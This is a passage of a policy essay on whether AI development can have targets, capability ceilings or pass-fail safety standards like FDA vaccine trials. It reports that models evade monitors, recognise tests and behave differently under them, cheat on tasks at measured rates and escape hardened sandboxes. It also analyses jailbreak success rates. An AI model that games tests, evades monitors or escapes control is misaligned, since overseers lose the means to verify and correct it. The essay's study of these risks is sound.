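Laye's plan depends on the federal government agreeing on a definition. The government recently had an occasion to write one, when President Trump ordered executive agencies on September 29, 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changed the term without changing which technologies federal law covers. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

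A spam filter counts as Super Intelligence under this definition, so companies met it decades ago and it can't serve as a target. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The deadline was November 28. On December 6, Giella (2026) still gave the old statutory definition as the one in force under the order, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She found agencies using both the old and new terms, sometimes on the same web page.

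Two members of Congress use "superintelligence" for a kind of AI they want to ban, while the administration uses almost the same word for all AI, which it wants to promote. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first condition is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI, since they reserve "superintelligence" for AI that *greatly* exceeds people in virtually every domain. The government has the power to settle on a definition, but its members would first have to agree on whether they want one.

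### How quickly benchmarks expire

A government could avoid definitions by choosing a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores are easy to check, but the best-known benchmarks do not stay difficult for long.

| Benchmark | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | None reported | 100% |
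| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

The two ARC tests measure whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. In ARC-AGI-2 it infers a pattern from a few examples, and in ARC-AGI-3 it explores interactive environments without instructions. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) report the early scores. The later scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

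The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported the first scores in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), and Anthropic reported the latest, for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

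A target can be good even if companies reach it quickly. Pfizer and Moderna passed the FDA's test within months, and it was still a good test because a vaccine that passed was useful. A score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 matters mainly as evidence that a system can reason about new problems, and people may stop accepting it as evidence once systems pass. The Remote Labor Index is better in this respect, since a system that can do its projects can presumably do similar work for paying customers.

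It is hard for a government to plan years ahead around targets that quickly become outdated. If officials had made ARC-AGI-3 a five-year goal in March 2026, when frontier models could do almost none of it, companies would have got most of the way there in eight months. Officials could then set a harder target, but each replacement would reduce the certainty that a published target is supposed to provide.

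The two ARC-AGI-3 scores raise a more basic problem, because both come from the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup, which is the software that presents the task to the model, tracks what has happened, and turns the model's answers into actions. It scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If a contract paid $1 billion for a score of at least 90%, OpenAI would receive the full amount or nothing depending on which setup the contract specified. If the contract instead paid $10 million for each percentage point, the choice of setup would change the payment by $297 million.

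It could also change who wins. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), so a prize for the best standard score would have gone to Anthropic at that point.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the adapted score is the fair one. Customers use a model together with other software, just as patients get a vaccine at the dose and interval that suit that vaccine, which the FDA let each company choose. The argument for the standard setup is that it makes models comparable and shows how much a model can do without special preparation. A buyer's preference should depend on whether it wants a model or a complete system, and on whether the adapted software would also help with its own tasks. Either way, the contract would have to specify in advance the setup, the number of attempts, the spending limit for each task and who runs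 the test. Otherwise the company and the government could agree on the benchmark and still disagree about whether the model had passed it. Paying for a score also gives companies a reason to build for the test, as Martin Marietta did with DARPA's vehicle.

### Targets with an exact test

Some goals for AI have tests stricter than a vaccine trial. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result was about as clear as that of the Trinity test and came almost as quickly.

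A contract for a proof like this would be easy to enforce. A computer can check the proof whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a correct proof will still be correct in ten years. The buyer doesn't have to understand the argument or trust the company. Somebody does have to confirm that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians meant, but that is far easier than reading 17 million lines.

The contract would still need to reward disproofs as well as proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. A government that had offered a prize only for proving the hypothesis would have paid nothing, even though the disproof was at least as important as a proof would have been.

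It should also require a version that a computer can check. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts that month and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project. A buyer would have had to rely on human reviewers for the rest.

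A correct proof may also be worth less than it seems if nobody understands it. The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now require a video of an author explaining each paper, because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A contract could require an explanation too, but people would then have to judge whether the explanation was good enough.

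These cases limit the claim that frontier AI has no agreed target. Nobody has agreed on what would complete the technology as a whole, but a government can define some of what it wants from AI very precisely. The same methods can prove that software meets a written specification, which might be worth paying for in power grid control systems. They don't help with goals nobody can specify that way, such as sound legal advice or a good school lesson. A vaccine had no formal specification either, but researchers could give it to 15,000 people and count how many fell ill.

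## Is there a level of capability at which development would stop?

Operation Warp Speed had a natural end. Pfizer's vaccine prevented 95% of cases, which left little room for improvement, and the size of the population limited how many doses the country could use. The program's 300 million doses would cover 150 million people at two doses each. New variants later created a need for boosters, but population size limited the number of those too.

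American AI policy sets no level of capability at which development would stop. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made it policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and that July his administration published a plan titled *Winning the Race*. Dominance is relative to other countries, so the capability it requires rises whenever a rival improves.

Even a ceiling that every country respected would conflict with the goal of staying ahead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and both countries agree to stop at the same level of capability. The Chinese companies would reach that level eight months after the American ones, ending the American lead.

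A race can still have a finish. President Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, but he chose a Moon landing as the goal, and no rival could undo it once Apollo had achieved it. The nuclear arms race had no such finish. After the Manhattan Project ended, the two superpowers built bombs for decades and eventually had to negotiate limits.

### Three kinds of limit

A capability ceiling forbids anyone from building a system above a set level. The bill by Sanders and Casar would create one by banning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks.

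A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government says that extra safeguards are required or development must stop. Development can continue once the safeguards are in place.

A reporting threshold only requires a company to tell the authorities what it is doing. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but it can go on to build a larger one.

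OpenAI's rules used to be closer to a ceiling on development. Its original framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below on its risk scale after safeguards were applied. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also decides what will end the halt.

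### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and work out how to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve security. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused all internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules.

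OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, disclosed that the company had also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28.

Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials run by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

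OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after its first warning. It judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other layers of protection for the requests Astra failed to refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers asked it to.

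The threshold had some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of its work and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and some of the other changes probably were too, so the threshold's own effect is hard to determine.

It did not stop OpenAI from building more capable systems. On November 5, the company introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it called a "major leap" in security research. GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month, rated Critical from the start. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

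The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then published its own evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had planted weaknesses in its earlier networks, but not in this one. The figures below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

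| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. AISI concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra became available.

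This case is evidence that people can define a dangerous level of AI capability. OpenAI wrote its definition more than a year before it had a model that met it, and a government institute later found evidence consistent with the company's judgment. The definition was good enough for people to tell when a model had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI had never promised to end development at that point.

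### Promises to stop alone

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Its main reason was that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

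That November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision as evidence. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They presumably don't all want a limit on capability, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement on where development should stop.

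Anthropic's position is consistent, since a pause by every company could be useful even if a pause by one is not. If the leading company is two months ahead and stops, it delays the most advanced AI by at most two months. But each company can argue that the others would continue, and if they all act on that argument, none of them stops. Anthropic is also one of the companies its competitors are trying to keep up with.

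Part of the safety standard in OpenAI's framework also depends on what rivals do, for similar reasons. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now argues for coordinated limits. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include a "speed limit" to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would not set a final level of capability.

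### Why is compute a weak proxy?

Governments have often based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is useful because a company can estimate the number before training starts, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a law later that year.

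A compute ceiling is hard to rely on because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer operations. A ceiling at 10^26 would have allowed all of them.

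The limit might still have stopped the strongest models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, another user pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's most capable models to have used more computation. But any fixed limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. A government would have to keep lowering its limit to hold capability steady, and would need to know how quickly companies' secret methods were improving.

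More efficient training also makes a ceiling harder to enforce. backslashN worries about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large chip clusters. If a dangerous model needs less compute, someone could train it on a cluster too small for inspectors to watch.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, in November 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a stronger model. It reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Under his proposal, each company would commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would cross a limit only after reaching a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models.

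Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Pachocki's limits are thresholds, each of which a company could pass when its monitoring was ready.

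*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would limit how a company uses its chips instead of how large a model it trains. In the paper's example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. That cuts the compute for this research by about 70% if the company's total stays the same, but if the company later has 3.3 times as many chips, the research gets as much compute as before. A cap on the share could slow a company down without setting a level of capability at which it must stop.

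### Should there be a ceiling?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

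Astra's release supports their case because it shows how quickly a company can decide that its own safeguards are sufficient. They don't need to know exactly where the danger begins, just as the FDA didn't need a calculation to set its 50% threshold. If passing the dangerous level might be irreversible, it makes sense to set the limit well below that level.

Thresholds may also be confirmed too late for AI that improves itself. One of OpenAI's tests for a Critical level of self-improvement is whether a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for example four weeks, for several months. If confirming that pace took three months, the company would have built about three more generations by then. An AI research scientist better than any human would also meet the Critical level, and this could give an earlier warning.

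One argument against a ceiling is that a ban on more advanced AI would delay its possible benefits, such as faster economic growth and new cures, along with its dangers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) raises this concern in its response to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI research. IFP considers the word "pace" vague. It would instead set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage companies that cross them to move staff and chips to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. IFP accepts that capabilities might still improve much faster under this plan than they do today.

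The other main objection is that a country might stop while its rivals continued. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that without an international agreement, rules on American companies could put them at a disadvantage, particularly against Chinese ones. An agreement would need a way to check how each country was using its chips, and no technology for this is mature. They estimate that barely 50 people in the world are working on the problem.

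This objection is stronger than the claim that a ceiling can't be defined, since legislators could write down a level as OpenAI did. But it applies only to stopping unilaterally, and the signers could answer that it is a reason to work on verification. The institute itself wants the government to fund that work and to discuss guidelines with China.

It also calls for the United States to extend its lead, partly to gain time to manage the risks. With an eight-month lead, American companies could stop development for up to eight months before a rival continuing at the same pace caught up. A government that valued the lead for this reason would have to be willing to give up some of it.

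## Is there a safety standard that a frontier model can pass or fail?

A government can judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release without deciding where AI development should end. The FDA judges drugs this way, one product at a time. On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which companies would release powerful AI models once they were "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

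The administration had previously opposed such oversight. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, attributes the change largely to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. The government's existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. But it depended on companies to cooperate, and in January Congress had approved no more than $10 million to expand it.

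Within five months of Hassett's interview, the administration had produced an executive order, a testing framework and an agreement with six companies, but none of them includes a published standard that a model can pass or fail.

### The June order and the August framework

President Trump called off a signing ceremony for an AI order on May 21 because he thought the order might weaken America's lead over China. He signed a version of it on June 2 without a ceremony (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

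The testing provisions in the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concern only models' cybersecurity capabilities. Agencies must develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

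All of this is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under the order, a company could release a model the day after the NSA found it extremely dangerous. The NSA's threshold determines which models the government examines, much as Operation Warp Speed's entry conditions determined which vaccines it would back, so it is not a pass mark either.

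The White House soon rejected Hassett's comparison. Sriram Krishnan, its outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on July 3 that "there will not be an FDA for AI." PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quotes him as objecting to an agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". Yet a few weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with no published rule for when it would stop a model.

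Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, supported the order overall but told O'Brien that the government might "weaponize" the NSA director's discretionary powers against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. A published standard would make that harder, because outsiders could check whether officials treated companies alike.

Agencies finished the testing framework by their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the testing metrics and start date were also secret. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News later ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

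There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Companies could train their models on published questions, and detailed hacking tests might help criminals. But the government could publish the pass mark and keep the questions secret, as examiners usually do.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

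Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
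2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and receives the auditors' reports.

The White House announced the Accord's first deadlines on December 3. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they must have "minimum internal standards" for their controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

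The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes White House wording that suggests each company will write its own minimum standards. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for those standards.

A standard like the FDA's would need a named harm, a way to measure how often it happens, an acceptable limit, and a qualified judge. The Accord partly meets the first requirement. It names "biosecurity," a subject area that can't be counted, and unintended access to computer systems, which is more concrete because investigators can count break-ins in a company's logs. But the four layers set no limit on the rate of any harm.

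The auditor would also be judging the controls, not the model. A monitor built to catch only the most serious misconduct could work exactly as intended while the model cheated on one task in twenty. This kind of audit resembles a factory inspection more than a clinical trial, and the FDA uses both.

The FDA asked COVID-19 vaccine makers for a specified amount of safety data and then weighed the benefits against the risks, without setting a maximum rate of side effects. An AI regulator could also work without a numerical limit for every harm, provided that it stated the evidence it wanted and had the power to refuse approval.

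Weighing benefits against risks would be harder for an AI model than for a vaccine, though. A person who gets a vaccine receives most of the protection and also bears the risk of side effects. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the patients are harmed even if they have never used the model.

### Who may audit a model?

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticizes the Accord for calling for independent assessments without saying who may carry them out, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One such conflict would be an evaluator reviewing controls it helped design. She also warns that an evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favorable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

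Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case for rules, arguing that they would protect both the public and careful auditors whom less careful competitors might undercut.

Auditors have a commercial interest in this argument. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as Desai's article discloses, and rules that favored accredited firms could bring it business. Anyone can check her main point against the text of the Accord, so the interest matters more for her proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and, where appropriate, accreditation. Strict accreditation might exclude small research groups that know a lot about AI models but little about formal auditing. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and professional auditors each have skills the other lacks.

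The companies don't pay the government's own testers, but those testers may not be independent of the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. White House officials also tried to change the FDA's vaccine guidance in 2020, but the FDA had legal authority over vaccines and a commissioner who refused. The testing center has no comparable power to approve or reject a model.

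### The European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more demanding than the Accord. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk" and names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

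For each risk, the company defines measurable levels, decides which it would accept, and explains why. It must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find any. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

The Act behind the code is mandatory. From August 2026, it is due to let the European Commission fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025 but still has to comply with the Act. It later signed the American Accord, which has no fines.

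Even so, the code has no common pass mark. Two companies could set different limits for the same risk and both comply, as long as the AI Office found their reasons adequate. It is as if the FDA had let each vaccine maker choose its own efficacy threshold and then reviewed the choice. The code's approach may be sensible while nobody knows the right limit, but a company can't be sure in advance what the AI Office will accept.

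| | FDA, COVID-19 vaccines | June 2026 order | Accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | COVID-19 and side effects | Misuse of cyber capabilities | Hacking, biological and chemical threats | Four named risks |
| Measurement | Events in vaccine and placebo groups | Classified tests | None specified | Chosen by the company |
| Limit | Efficacy thresholds; benefits must outweigh risks | None for release | None specified | Chosen by the company |
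| Judge | FDA | NSA director, who decides only which models are covered | Auditor hired by the company | Company, supervised by the AI Office |

### A measured rate without a limit

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents from different companies cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. The table shows five of the models and which would have passed under three hypothetical limits.

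| Model | Runs in which it cheated | 1% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No government or standards body has said which limit is right. The exact threshold made no difference to the first two vaccines, but for these models the choice between 1% and 10% determines whether one passes or three. Krishnan said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but any official who set a limit in this range would know which companies it favored. That is a good reason to set limits before testing the models, as the FDA did for the vaccines.

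A cheating rate also doesn't measure harm. An agent that fakes the result of a minor software test does less damage than one that breaks into another company's computers to find the answers. A regulator would need to count serious cases separately, as the FDA did with severe COVID-19, and consider how people use the model. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that did a million tasks would cheat on 8,000 of them. This might be tolerable if people checked the work, but not if the agent was running a power grid.

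### What carries over from vaccine trials?

Much of the FDA's method would work for narrow questions about AI. A regulator could choose the outcome and the pass mark before seeing the results. It could keep the graders from knowing which company's model they were grading. It could also use a control group to measure how much a model helps, for example by randomly assigning people to attempt a task with or without it.

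The FDA's rule about confidence intervals also applies here. With a measured rate of 0.8%, one would need about 5,400 independent runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was under 1%.

Monitoring an AI model after release could be easier than monitoring a vaccine. Doctors had to notice and report the rare blood clots caused by the Janssen vaccine, while an AI company can search its own records of what its models did. This works only for models that run on the company's computers. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't watch how they use it or recall it.

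A drug approval also covers a particular use and dose. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, since the same model may write poetry and manage a company's servers. A regulator could approve models for specified uses, but would then have to prevent other uses or accept that the approval covered only part of the risk.

### How many clean runs are enough?

By the rule of three, if a model completes 30,000 runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If it fails once, the same conclusion requires about 47,000 runs.

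A large company can afford this. AISI's runs on its hardest simulated network cost a median of $168 each with GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, and many tests are far cheaper. The runs can also be done at the same time, whereas a vaccine trial has to wait for people to catch the disease.

Making the runs representative is much harder. Suppose a tester picks 25 scenarios and runs each one 1,200 times, with no failures. Those 30,000 clean runs provide only 25 chances to find a kind of situation in which the model fails. Even if the tester had chosen the scenarios at random from everything the model would encounter in use, the model could still fail in up to about 11% of situations. Testing each scenario more often would not lower that figure. In practice, nobody has a list of all the situations to choose from at random.

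Vaccine trials have a milder version of this problem. The volunteers may be healthier than the public, for example, but human bodies are similar enough that results from 30,000 varied volunteers usually apply to other people. There is less reason to expect that a model that behaves well when writing software will also behave well when it negotiates a contract or finds a password.

### Models that recognize tests

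Some models can tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. The best model distinguished tests from real use at well above chance, though not as well as people did. Models have become much more capable since then.

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, 30,000 clean runs show only how it behaves under observation. Emissions regulators had the same problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Software in the cars detected laboratory tests and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

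European regulators now also test cars on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to build tests from real tasks and compare the results with records of ordinary use. If a model cheated in 1% of tests and 5% of comparable real tasks, the regulator would know not to trust the tests. But for dangerous behavior, such as helping someone make a weapon, testers can't safely use real tasks.

### Deliberate misuse

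A model's failure rate, unlike a vaccine's, depends on whether people are trying to make it fail. If a disguised request for forbidden help succeeds once in 10,000 independent tries, an attacker who makes 30,000 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To establish that a failure rate is low, testers therefore need about as many clean runs as an attacker needs tries to succeed.

Real attackers may need far fewer attempts. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disguised hacking requests in one set of OpenAI's tests. If each attempt had the same 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also learn from each failure and share a working method that others can use immediately. OpenAI's other safeguards might still catch these requests, or the company could ban the user.

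A standard for misuse would therefore have to specify the attacker as well as the rate. For example, it could require that a team of ten experts with a month and $100,000 be unable to get a model to do certain things. A model can clearly fail such a test, but a pass is harder to interpret because a better team might have succeeded.

### Frequent updates

Vaccine makers sell the product they tested, while AI companies keep changing theirs. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by less than three months, so the FDA's two-month rule would have taken up most of the time between them. Desai mentions a new service from two assurance organizations that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. That schedule would have been too slow to examine both models before release.

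Regulators already let makers of seasonal influenza vaccines change the strains without a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents disease, because decades of experience suggest that the change is unlikely to make the vaccine dangerous. AI developers have less reason for such confidence, because a modest amount of additional training can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. A regulator could require the full set of tests after major changes and a shorter set after minor ones, but someone would have to decide which changes count as major.

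### Harms too rare or too large to sample

Sampling is least useful for the harms that worry many AI researchers most, such as a model helping to start a pandemic or escaping human control. Showing that a model fails in at most one in a billion runs would require 3 billion runs without a failure, and a single failure outside a simulation could be a disaster.

Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure in an aircraft system to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. That is too long to test by flying, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of parts, and they add backups so that one broken part can't bring down the plane. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates, and two safeguards that rely on similar models may fail together.

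Companies and governments therefore test whether a model would be *capable* of causing such a harm, as OpenAI does with its Critical threshold. This is a proxy, like the FDA's use of mild disease in place of deaths. Later studies could check the FDA's proxy against actual deaths, but nobody can check a proxy for AI catastrophe this way until one has happened, so a regulator would have to leave a wide margin for error.

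### Could a narrow standard work now?

A government could still set standards for specific, common failures. The Accord's clause about unintended access is a good place to start. A regulator could define unauthorized access, publish a limit of 1 in 10,000 runs, and test each major release on tasks it kept secret. As with any benchmark, it would also have to specify the software around the model and the number of attempts. It could then compare the results with the company's records from real use.

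Critics could reply that a model might pass this test and still be dangerous in some other way, so an official certificate would create false confidence. The FDA likewise worried that people would rely on weak vaccines. A regulator could reduce the risk by certifying only that the model did not show the failure it was tested for, though companies would probably advertise the result as proof that the model was safe.

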